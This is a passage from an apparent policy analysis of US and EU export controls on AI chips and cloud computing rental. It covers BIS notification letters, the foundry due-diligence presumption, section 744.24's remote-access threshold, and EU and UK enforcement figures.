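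If EU authorities or BIS know of a risk, they can notify the supplier, which then needs a licence regardless of what it knew before. A US "is-informed" letter can cover a named product, customer or use if BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to one of the purposes in its end-use rules.

BIS has used these letters several times to control AI chips and the tools for making them:

| Date | Recipients | What needed a licence | What happened next |
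|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Nvidia and AMD | The A100, H100 and MI250 chips, for China and Russia | BIS put such chips on the control list six weeks later |
| November 2024 | TSMC | Advanced AI chips made for Chinese customers | BIS issued a rule for all foundries two months later |
| April 2025 | Nvidia and AMD | The H20 and MI308 chips, for China | The government said three months later that it would approve licences |
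| May 2025 | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Chip-design software, for China | BIS withdrew the requirement about six weeks later |

The main advantage is speed. In August 2022 no list entry required a licence to sell the A100 to an ordinary Chinese customer. Nvidia received a letter from BIS on 26 August, and the licence requirement applied immediately. BIS did not have to draft a new list entry, consult other countries or ask for public comments. Nvidia told investors that the government was concerned about military use in China and Russia, and that about $400 million of sales that quarter might be affected.

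The letters still used thresholds. Nvidia's 2022 letter also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both computing power and link speed. The H20 letter covered other Nvidia chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, neither of which the control list measured at the time. In effect, each letter was a private control list for one company, and BIS could choose the parameters after seeing the product it wanted to stop.

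Speed is less useful if the government learns of the problem late. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had needed a US licence to supply Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a piece of silicon made by TSMC. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese design company linked to the bitcoin-mining firm Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. The letter to TSMC followed in November, but CSIS later reported that Huawei had already obtained more than two million such pieces.

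A letter also binds only the company that receives it. BIS had to write to Nvidia and AMD separately in 2022, and a start-up with a similar chip could have kept selling until it received its own letter. BIS does not normally publish the letters, so competitors may learn of them only when a publicly traded company has to disclose one to its shareholders. BIS can instead notify everyone through a public notice or by amending its rules, but then the buyer also learns of the restriction and can switch to a different front company.

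BIS can also warn a supplier without requiring a licence. In 2024 it described "red flag" letters, which tell a supplier that a particular customer may be diverting goods. The supplier must then investigate before selling to that customer again. The letter also makes it much harder for the supplier to claim ignorance later.

The letters on chip-design software forced the three suppliers to stop much of their Chinese business immediately, and Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts. BIS then lifted the restriction as part of a trade understanding with China. If letters become a bargaining tool in trade talks, suppliers have less reason to treat them as evidence of weapons or military risk.

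### Presuming that a chip needs a licence

Better warning signs might not have solved the problem in the TSMC case. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, often for hundreds of customers, and may not know what a finished chip will do or who will buy it. TSMC had made an earlier Ascend chip for Huawei, so its engineers might have recognised a successor, but it would be harder to prove that the company knew. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, therefore shifted the burden to the manufacturer.

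The rule applies to logic chips made with roughly 16-nanometre or more advanced processes. BIS presumes that each such chip belongs in the upper tier of the US list (3A090.a) and is meant for data centres, so the foundry or packaging company needs a licence wherever that entry requires one. It can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- The chip's designer has approved or authorised status with BIS.
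- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed places, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirms the same count.

BIS used transistors because a manufacturer can count them without trusting the designer's account of what the chip does. BIS's guidance on a related red flag explains that a foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the area of the silicon by the transistor density of the manufacturing process. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a plausible figure for a 7-nanometre process, any piece of silicon smaller than about 333 square millimetres has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the estimate is too close to the limit, the foundry can get a more exact count from the design file. Most phone processors have fewer than 30 billion transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion.

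The transistor count is only a rough guide to AI performance. An H100 scaled down to 30 billion transistors, with its arithmetic speed falling in proportion, would have a TPP of about 5,900. That is above the 4,800 threshold, so the chip would legally need a licence, but a foundry that looked only at the transistor count would not presume so. A designer could exploit this difference to get such a chip made without a licence.

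In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade press report, designers can no longer use the transistor tests to do so if they are located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, or if their ultimate parent company is based in one of these countries. The aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in Southeast Asia, dividing an AI chip into designs below the transistor limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries.

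These designers can now overcome the presumption only through their status with BIS. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that an authorised designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries and have no ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to BIS. Designers must apply for approved status. In April, BIS (2026) moved the application deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, designers who have applied can count as authorised for 180 days.

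The narrower rule should make a scheme like the suspected Huawei one harder to repeat, because a new design company can't clear itself with a low transistor count. It also burdens firms that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. A Singaporean company that designs car chips on a 16-nanometre process may now need BIS approval, or its foundry may need a licence. 이 reports that Korean manufacturers worry about losing business from small designers like this, which had relied on the transistor tests.

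BIS applies a different presumption to Chinese-made chips at 3A090 performance levels. It set this out in May 2025, in guidance issued on the same day as its policy statement on AI training, and named Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. BIS argued that such chips were likely designed or produced using American technology or software without the necessary licence.

The legal basis is General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item they know was involved in a violation. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) explains that the guidance relies on the "high probability" part of the knowledge definition. By announcing that a violation was highly probable, BIS gave every reader of the guidance a reason to be aware of that probability. A data centre in Malaysia with Ascend chips would have to stop using them unless its supplier could show that BIS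 had authorised them, or BIS now gave permission. Crowell & Moring expects the presumption to be hard to overcome.

That is a large claim to base on a guidance document. A data centre could still argue in court that BIS had not shown a violation for its own chips, and BIS has little power over companies inside China that use them. The guidance probably has more effect on foreign data centres and banks that also depend on American suppliers. Neither presumption covers chips that are really below the list's thresholds. A foundry can overcome the presumption for such a chip, at least with BIS's help, and the Ascend guidance does not mention slower Chinese chips.

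### A data centre's new tenant

Suppose a distributor receives an order for 5,000 unlisted AI chips from a data-centre company in Malaysia. The company plans to rent all of them to a single tenant, a six-week-old firm with a one-page website. Unknown to the distributor, the tenant is a front for a Chinese institute that designs nuclear missiles and will use the chips for that work. The US and EU weapons clauses both cover this use, so whether the distributor needs a licence depends on what it has learned before shipping.

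| What the distributor has | United States | Netherlands | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email from the data-centre company that names the institute and its project | Licence needed | Exporter must notify the authority, which decides | Licence needed |
| Evidence that the tenant shares an address and a technical director with the institute, and a refusal to say who owns it | Licence probably needed, since BIS could infer knowledge | Probably no duty | Licence probably needed |
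| Only the tenant's age, its thin website and an offer to pay a year's rent in advance | Distributor must investigate | No duty | Uncertain |
| No warning signs, but an official notice about the tenant | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The email is the easiest case but the least likely, because a front company exists to keep the institute's name out of such messages. The choice of standard matters most for the second set of facts. An American distributor who shipped anyway would be taking a serious risk. A Dutch distributor could argue that it was never actually aware of a missile project, although the Commission's warning against passivity would weaken that argument if the distributor had made no enquiries.

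The third case is probably the most common, and the clauses handle it badly. The signs suggest somebody may be hiding behind the tenant, but nothing points to missiles. The tenant could equally be an honest start-up, or a Chinese retailer that wants to train a shopping assistant without attracting attention. An American distributor has to ask about the tenant, and the data-centre company may reply that it develops customer-service software. If the answer is plausible and the tenant's papers are in order, the distributor can reasonably treat the red flag as resolved. In Italy, it is doubtful whether an unexplained tenant alone gives grounds for suspecting a *weapons* use.

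Ownership would matter more if the chips were on the US list. A tenant with a Chinese parent could then trigger a licence requirement under the November 2026 rule for data centres if it rented enough computing power, whatever it planned to do. BIS requires exporters to check customers' direct and indirect ownership to comply with that rule. For unlisted chips, Chinese ownership is only one more warning sign. If the owner were the retailer, even an email describing the training run in full would not trigger the weapons clauses.

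A BIS rule of September 2025 would make ownership matter for all goods by extending the Entity List to companies that listed parties own by half or more. It would also require suppliers who know of a listed owner to find out the size of its stake. BIS suspended the rule that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a front company wholly owned by a listed institute is not automatically subject to the institute's restrictions, though a supplier who knows of the connection has a red flag to resolve.

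Official notice fully solves the distributor's problem, but someone in government must first connect the tenant to the institute. Once the distributor has its letter, the data-centre company could order from another distributor that may not know about the letter. The institute could also set up a new tenant under a different name. BIS could respond with a public notice covering every supplier to that data centre, but this would also block its honest tenants.

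If the data-centre company buys the chips in January and the tenant first appears in March, the distributor can fall outside all four triggers, because it had nothing to know or suspect when it shipped. By March the data-centre company has the chips and is in the best position to ask who the tenant is. For listed chips, Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule also covers such later changes of use, even if the current holder took no part in the original sale. For unlisted chips, the data-centre company's duty depends on whether giving a tenant remote access counts as an export or a transfer.

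## Whether renting computing power counts as an export

When the Malaysian data-centre company takes on its new tenant in March, the chips do not move. Export licensing applies to goods, software and technology that move or change hands, so it is unclear whether it applies to a customer who only uses a machine remotely. US officials decided in 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, but they have since found ways to control some rentals without reversing that decision.

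### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the export rules applied to cloud computing, explaining that customers ran programs on its machines and that it could not see what those programs did. BIS (2009) replied in January that this service was outside the export rules, because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider does make an export, however, if it sends the customer controlled software or unpublished manuals.

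BIS also concluded that the provider doesn't have to ask about a customer's nationality, since the service isn't subject to the rules. It added that if the customer sends the results abroad, the provider is normally not the exporter, because the customer is the one who benefits.

The company also asked about an older BIS rule that let exporters ship certain fast computers without a licence if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, in person or over a network. The company argued that this condition made no sense in a cloud, where software sends each job to whichever machine is free. BIS agreed that the condition does not apply when nobody can tell which machine a customer is using. That was reasonable for the small jobs of 2009, but it fits AI training poorly, because a developer training a large model usually reserves a fixed block of chips for weeks or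 months, and the operator knows which ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign customer who uses a program on an American server without downloading it sends in data and gets processed data back. BIS concluded that no software had left the country. Foreign government users could therefore run encryption software on the server even if downloading it might have required a licence.

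By this reasoning, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one. Even a company on the Entity List, which needs a licence to receive almost any American product, could arguably rent computing power because it would receive no product. Both opinions were letters about particular facts, and BIS warned in the first that different facts might lead to different obligations. But the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes them as BIS's consistent position until November 2026.

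### Controlling the delivery or the help

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can still control the chips before anyone rents them. If an American chip is on the control list, BIS can refuse the licence to send it to a data centre or set conditions on who may use it. In 2024, the bureau's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* allowed data centres that BIS had approved in advance to receive chips more quickly.

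Control over chip deliveries gives the US the most leverage over an operator before the chips arrive. Afterwards, an operator that wants no more American chips has less reason to refuse a forbidden customer. US rules partly address this by treating a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", which can need a licence even if the item never moves. So even if renting out a chip is not an export, a new tenant may bring the rental under this rule by changing what the chip is used for.

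This partly answers the question for the Malaysian data centre and its 5,000 unlisted chips. The US weapons clauses cover in-country transfers of any item subject to the EAR. If the operator learns that its tenant designs nuclear missiles, the chips' end use has arguably changed, and the operator would then need a licence to continue. BIS reasoned this way about advanced chips in its May 2025 policy statement. The 2009 opinion did not discuss changes of use, so an operator could still argue that it had only sold a service.

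BIS can also regulate the person who provides the service. In 2009 it told the company that section 744.6, the rule on support by US persons, applied to cloud computing even though the export rules otherwise did not. An American provider needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. The provider did not have to consider the customer's nationality.

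Section 744.6 applies regardless of the chip involved, which makes it the closest thing in US law to a catch-all for rented computing power. But it has two large gaps. It restricts only US persons, which excludes a Malaysian operator without American staff or owners, and it does not forbid civilian training.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would change the law by adding "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department can control, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location than the item's, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

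The definition covers any item "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether or not it is on a control list. BIS could therefore write a catch-all for rented computing power that includes slow American chips no list entry covers. The bill's supporters described a narrower purpose. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, gave the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips "already subject to U.S. control" in an overseas data centre. He also told the House that the bill concerned users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, although its text covers foreign persons generally.

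Under the bill, remote access would include access on a "negligent" basis, a lower standard than the knowledge the current clauses require. A provider that failed to make obvious checks might then face civil penalties even if it was not aware of a high probability of a prohibited use. The bill leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. The Commerce Department would have to inform two congressional committees about planned rules and their economic effects, but would not need the committees' approval.

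The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in June, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Bill Overview*. PolicySoup's *S. 3519 (119th) Congressional Activities* shows that the committee has also had a Senate version since December 2025. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

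A more modest proposal, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, said companies needed "legal clarity" to do so. The bill would help providers that already suspect misuse but would not require any provider to look for it.

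### Section 744.24

The administration acted before the Senate did. Section 744.24 of the export rules took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which applies while the public is still commenting on it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

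The rule does not declare that renting is an export. It controls delivery, and a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips if four conditions are met:

1. The items are on the US list. Morrison Foerster specify the chips in entry 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), the computers in 4A090, and related items, software and technology.
2. The supplier has knowledge, at the time of the transaction, that a data centre will use them to provide computing power to certain customers, directly or indirectly.
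3. Those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China.
4. The computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total.

The first condition makes section 744.24 an end-use control on listed goods rather than a catch-all. A data centre operator can therefore rent any number of unlisted chips to a Chinese developer without a licence under this section. The H20, for example, falls just outside 3A090. If a Malaysian company rented a Chinese developer the 196,000 H20s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, section 744.24 would not apply. The supercomputer clause would not apply either, because the machines would be outside China.

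The second condition uses the familiar definition of knowledge, but the supplier has to know roughly how much computing power the customer will get and where the customer or its parent is based, rather than whether a weapon or an army is involved. These facts are much easier to establish than the purpose of a training run. Because the rule covers indirect access, a data centre that serves a Chinese company through a Singaporean reseller is still subject to the licence requirement.

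The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence. Morrison Foerster add that the owner can't avoid the rule by installing the chips in a foreign-made server. Other US rules can exempt a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but section 744.24 has no such exception.

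Data centres that served these customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". It seems to be threatening mainly to cut off their supply of chips, which is a serious threat only to operators that want to expand.

Officials decide on applications case by case, with no general presumption of denial. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, because BIS does not consider them the same national security threat. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent thousands of H100s abroad to rank its products, but the data centre would need a licence if the retailer used them to train a general-purpose shopping assistant. The exemption brings back the problem from 2008. The same chips can do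 both jobs, so an operator that cannot see its customers' programs has to rely on what the customers say they are running.

In the same rule, BIS began requiring a licence for shipments of listed chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the reporting conditions are met. BIS can therefore ask about future tenants before most deliveries to those countries. Section 744.24 matters more for chips already there, US-owned data centres, and places where shipments do not otherwise need a licence.

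### What 758 chips can do

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre can provide a Chinese company with up to 758 of them without reaching the 12,000,000 threshold at which section 744.24 requires a licence. About 300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or just over four full racks, also reach that threshold.

At 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, 758 H100s have a combined peak of about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, they sustain 3 × 10¹⁷ and complete about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. Training with 8-bit arithmetic could up to double this total, because a chip that does twice as many operations at half the bit length has the same TPP.

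The next table compares this capacity with the runs and thresholds discussed earlier. The DeepSeek V3 and R1 rows use the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for its H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The other rows assume 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation.

| Work | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on another model's answers | About an hour and a half |
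| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 | 8 days |
| The whole DeepSeek V3 training run | 5 months |
| A run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 months |
| A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10 years |

The threshold is thus low enough to stop anyone from training a frontier model from scratch at a single site without a licence. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent access to enough computing power to train or run advanced models. But a developer that already has a strong base model, perhaps one published by someone else, can do a lot of the later work on 758 chips. The threshold also limits capacity rather than total use, so a tenant can keep using its 758 chips for years.

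### One tenant at ten addresses

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 750 H100s from each of ten separately owned data centres in different countries. Each site provides about 11.9 million TPP, just below the threshold. The developer has 7,500 chips in total, which could complete about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days if they worked together without loss.

The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose connections, including digital ones, let them pool machines, share work and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. Two halls that one company runs as a single cloud region clearly fit. The ten sites fit less well, because their owners haven't connected them. If the developer's own software passes updates between them over the internet, they are sharing one workload, and BIS could argue that this makes them linked.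 The owners could reply that they run ten separate businesses that share a customer.

Even if BIS won that argument, each owner would need knowledge of the link. An order for 750 chips, just below the 759 that would trigger the rule, is suspicious in itself. A request for an unusually fast connection to a competitor's site would be another warning sign. But an owner that sees only an ordinary-sized order from a company with a plausible business has little reason to suspect that nine others exist.

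The developer may not need to link the sites. It could generate practice answers for reinforcement learning at six of them, test new designs at three and serve customers from the last. Little of this requires fast communication between sites. If the developer trains its main model in China on domestic chips, using rented chips for this other work can still free up a large share of its own chips for that training run.

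It is also unclear whose computing power counts towards the total, because BIS refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s at one site, the first wording suggests that none of them reaches the threshold, while the second could mean that the site needs a licence for all 1,000 chips. Counting customers together would burden data centres that serve many small Chinese customers, but counting them separately would make it easier for a developer to avoid the requirement by splitting its order among companies that appear unrelated.

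The following table applies the rule to several arrangements, assuming that the supplier or operator knows who the customer is.

| What a Chinese AI company rents | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|
| 700 H100s at one site in Malaysia | No, because they total 11.1 million TPP |
| 1,000 H100s at one site in Malaysia | Yes |
| 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | Yes |
| 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites | No, unless someone knows of facts that make them linked |
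| 196,000 H20s at one site in Malaysia | No, because the chips are unlisted |
| 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for product recommendations | No, because of the exemption |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia | Probably not |

BIS describes the rule as covering data centres "wherever located", but a licence requirement still needs an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. Chips that stay in the United States, such as those in a Virginia data centre, undergo none of these. An American provider that rents them to a Chinese company would still be subject to section 744.6 if it knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. For civilian training, BIS's 2009 opinion seems to remain in force, which may be why Wiley concludes that the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it. The Remote Access Security Act would let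 BIS cover these rentals, because its definition depends on the user's location, not on whether the chip has left the country.

### Cloud rental under EU law

The EU regulation treats three things as exports: goods that leave the EU's customs territory, goods re-exported from it, and software or technology transmitted electronically to a destination outside it. Suppose a provider in Frankfurt rents AI chips to a developer in Beijing. The chips stay in Frankfurt, so no goods are exported. The developer supplies its own programs and data and receives only processing, which is neither software nor technology.

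The rule on electronic transmission is still broader than the American opinions in one respect, because it includes "making available in an electronic form" software and technology to people outside the EU. If the Frankfurt provider offered controlled design software on its server, a licensing office could treat that as an export even if the developer only used the program there. BIS reached the opposite result in 2014. The broader wording is of limited use for AI training, because most of the software involved is freely available and the regulation generally does not control software in the public domain.

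Guidance from the European Commission and Germany's export control office, BAFA, covers cases where people outside the EU can open controlled technology stored on a cloud server, such as the drawings for a centrifuge. An engineering firm that shares such drawings through a cloud folder may need a licence. The guidance doesn't make renting out a processor an export, because the customer learns nothing about the controlled item by using it.

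The developer's finished model does leave Frankfurt when the developer downloads it. If the model is software or technology as the regulation defines them, the download is an electronic export, and the catch-all in Article 4 could apply if the developer had trained the model for a missile programme. But the exporter is the person who decides to send the file. That would normally be the developer in Beijing, not the Frankfurt provider, much as BIS concluded about results in 2009. A licence requirement is also difficult to enforce against a company with no presence in Europe.

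Article 8, on technical assistance, looks more promising. It defines assistance as technical support for repairs, development, manufacture, assembly, testing or maintenance, "or any other technical service". Renting out processors is a technical service in the everyday sense, but the forms of assistance the definition mentions (instruction, advice, training, passing on skills and consulting) all involve people helping other people. An engineer in Frankfurt who spends a month tuning the developer's training code provides technical assistance on most readings, but an automated service that rents out processors when a customer clicks a button probably does not.

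Article 8 covers little AI training, even on a broad reading. It applies only to the weapons and military uses in Article 4, and only if the provider is aware of such a use or the authorities have notified it of one. The assistance must also relate to items on the EU's control list, unless a member state has extended the rule to unlisted items. A licensing office would have to decide whether the relevant item was the chip in Frankfurt or the missile in China. If it was the missile, it would not matter that the provider's chips were unlisted, and Article 8 would work somewhat like the US-person rule.

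The EU can control computing services by naming them directly, as it did in its nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia. The package, adopted in October 2025, banned EU companies from providing high-performance computing services, including those based on AI chips, to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. It also banned access to AI models and to platforms for training them. The ban applies regardless of the chip's specifications, the size of the run or what the provider knows about its purpose. However, it is a sanction on one country and required the unanimous agreement of EU governments, which would be unlikely to agree on the same for China. China's own export control law already covers services, so the Chinese government would not need to settle whether rental is an export.

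### Objections from cloud providers, and the replies

Cloud companies, including the one that wrote to BIS in 2008, have long argued that they cannot police what customers do with rented machines. They also have good reasons not to look, because customers pay for confidentiality and a provider that inspected their programs might break privacy law or lose their business. Apart from its recommender exemption, Section 744.24 avoids this objection, because a provider knows how many chips it has rented out and can ask who owns the customer. A purpose-based catch-all for unlisted chips would face the objection in full, since only the purpose would distinguish a forbidden rental from a permitted one.

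Ownership checks also cost money, particularly for small providers whose customers sign up with a credit card. Trade groups made this objection in 2024 to a Commerce Department proposal that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report large training runs. The cost is much easier to justify above 12 million TPP (759 H100s), because a contract of that size normally involves lawyers and a credit check anyway. Smaller orders are more of a problem if providers have to find out whether several customers have the same parent and add their orders together.

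Another worry is that customers will switch to foreign providers. If only American providers had to refuse a Chinese developer, a Malaysian or Emirati competitor could take the contract and use the same Nvidia chips. Section 744.24 addresses this by applying to the chip, whatever the provider's nationality. A foreign operator gains an advantage only if it uses chips outside the rule, such as slower American ones or chips that BIS has no authority over. Section 744.6, by contrast, covers every kind of chip but binds only US persons, so it does put American providers at a disadvantage.

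The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the status of earlier deployments with remote access for Chinese companies "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably have believed that renting chips to a Chinese company was lawful. It could also argue that if renting is a service and not an export, starting to rent can't be a transfer either. BIS can reply that it regulates the chips, and that their end use changes when the customer changes. This is a fair reading when one tenant takes over a whole block of chips for months, but it is harder to defend when a thousand customers share the same machines from hour to hour. A court may never settle the point, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action.

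Supporters of a broader law answer the service argument with a simple principle, which Bill Huizenga put to the House in January: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed section 744.24 as a step in that direction. The principle works well for an H100, which a Chinese company cannot buy without a licence, but it gives no reason to restrict rental of an unlisted chip that the same company could lawfully buy and install in China.

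Providers have until January 19, 2027, to comment on the rule, and Morrison Foerster advises them to focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese-owned customers from the rest. This would make an operator's records easier to check, but it could also help the operator keep each group of machines under 12 million TPP. BIS would then have to decide whether the separation was real.

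## How often catch-all clauses are used and punished

The US rule on data centres is only weeks old and has no enforcement record. Weapons catch-alls do have an enforcement record, since the United States widened its clause in 1991 and the EU's has applied since 1995. Britain, which publishes the clearest figures, often uses its catch-alls to stop sales but has hardly ever punished anyone under them.

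### Four meanings of reliable

Someone who calls a catch-all clause reliable could mean several things, and the public record answers some of them much better than others.

| Question | What governments publish |
|---|---|
| How often do officials or exporters invoke the clause? | Licences for unlisted goods in the EU; refusals and stopped shipments in the UK |
| How often do suppliers comply? | Nothing direct, only inspections of companies that already hold licences |
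| How often do authorities find breaches? | The number found, usually for all export controls together |
| How often do they punish the breaches they find? | Totals for all export controls, and a few court cases |

Nobody knows how many breaches go undetected, so the number discovered doesn't show how common breaches are. This is a problem for any law, but it is worse for a catch-all because breaches are harder to detect. A customs officer who finds a listed machine tool in a crate can ask for the licence. But if the crate holds an unlisted pump, the shipment may look lawful, because whether it is a breach depends on what the seller knew.

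A clause can also fail even when every supplier complies with it, for example when a front company deceives an honest supplier. Breach statistics don't include these sales.

### What the EU figures contain

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), member states refused 487 dual-use exports in 2024, worth about €0.2 billion. They reported 270 infringements of the export control rules, up from 192 in 2023, and imposed 144 penalties, up from 122. None of these figures separates catch-all cases from the rest.

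The European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) attributes the refusals to security risks connected with the goods' end use. But officials consider end use when they license listed goods too, so 487 is only an upper limit on the number of catch-all refusals. (It leaves out surveillance tools, which the Commission counts separately.)

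The counts of infringements and penalties are even less informative. The Commission doesn't report the goods involved or the size of the fines, so an infringement could be a missile part for Iran or a listed laser shipped under an expired licence. Dividing the 144 penalties by the 270 infringements doesn't give a punishment rate, because many of the penalties probably concern breaches from earlier years. The 41 percent rise in infringements may reflect more breaches, more checks or better reporting. It is unlikely to reflect more staff, since the number of officials working on the controls hardly changed.

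The Commission's figure of €3.2 billion for individual licences in the category "other/non-listed" looks more promising. But the data tables that the European Commission published with the report show that most of it has little to do with catch-alls. They divide licences for goods outside the EU list into two types, and adding up the member states' entries gives these totals:

| Type of licence, 2024 | Licences | Value |
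|---|---|---|
| Under a national control measure | 223 | €2.95 billion |
| For non-listed items | 161 | €263 million |

National control measures are often national lists, like the Dutch one for chip-making machines. France and Spain account for nearly all of the €2.95 billion. Spain's entry under "other/non-listed" is €914,207,352, which exactly matches the value of its national-measure licences. So most of the €3.2 billion seems to be goods that some government had already named.

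The 161 licences in the second row are the best available count of catch-all licences in the EU. They account for about 8 percent of the €3.2 billion, and fewer than one was issued for every hundred ordinary individual licences. The Czech Republic issued the most, 48, while France issued 13 that made up more than half the value of the 161.

Germany reported 5,924 ordinary individual licences and none for non-listed items. At least one German exporter very likely had an unlisted sale that raised concern, but officials may have refused such sales, cleared them without a formal licence or counted them elsewhere. Differences in the knowledge standard don't explain the pattern. The Czech Republic requires a licence when an exporter has grounds for suspicion, according to its entry in the Official Journal of the European Union. Austria has the same requirement and also reported no licences for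 non-listed items.

Officials allowed all 161 sales. Refusals would be better evidence of whether the clause stops any sales, but the 487 include them without listing them separately.

The tables also show few licences for services. In 2024 member states reported issuing seven for brokering and one for technical assistance, which was issued in Italy and worth €11,000. France gave no figure for either type and the Netherlands gave none for technical assistance, so the true totals may be higher. The rules on technical assistance are the part of EU law that comes closest to covering cloud rental. With so few licences, officials have had little practice in applying these rules, and some providers may not realise that the rules could apply to them.

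### British refusals and convictions

The UK kept the EU's catch-all clauses after Brexit and has since widened one. Since May 2022, its military end-use control has covered unlisted goods for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed country, or for anyone acting on their behalf. The UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) breaks down refusals by reason, which the Commission's report does not.

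| Refusals citing a catch-all for non-listed goods | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 77 | 33 | 34 |
| Military end use | 447 | 296 | 194 |

Officials often give several reasons for one refusal, so the two rows may overlap. At least one of these catch-alls was therefore a reason for between 194 and 228 of the 508 individual licence refusals Britain issued in 2025, or 38 to 45 percent. The true share may be slightly higher, because the government counts refusals under the older part of the military clause together with those under its arms embargoes. Britain refused more sales of unlisted goods in 2025 than the whole EU reported licensing in 2024.

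Refusals under the military clause fell by more than half in two years, and the government does not explain why. Exporters may have stopped applying for licences they expected to be refused, or buyers may have found suppliers elsewhere. The figures for 2023 and 2024 may also be incomplete, because officials had trouble extracting data from a new computer system during that period.

Catch-all cases can also begin without an application. In 2025 the authorities stopped unlisted goods from leaving the country in 77 cases because they saw a risk of military or weapons use.

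The UK government records only two convictions for export control offences between 2021 and 2025, and neither was for a catch-all breach, because both involved goods on a control list. In 2022 the laboratory supplier VWR International was fined £660 plus costs for sending 4 kilograms of a controlled chemical to Pakistan. In 2024 EDM Limited received an £80,000 penalty for exporting military training equipment to Qatar. Ten criminal investigations were under way in 2025, and four of them were awaiting trial.

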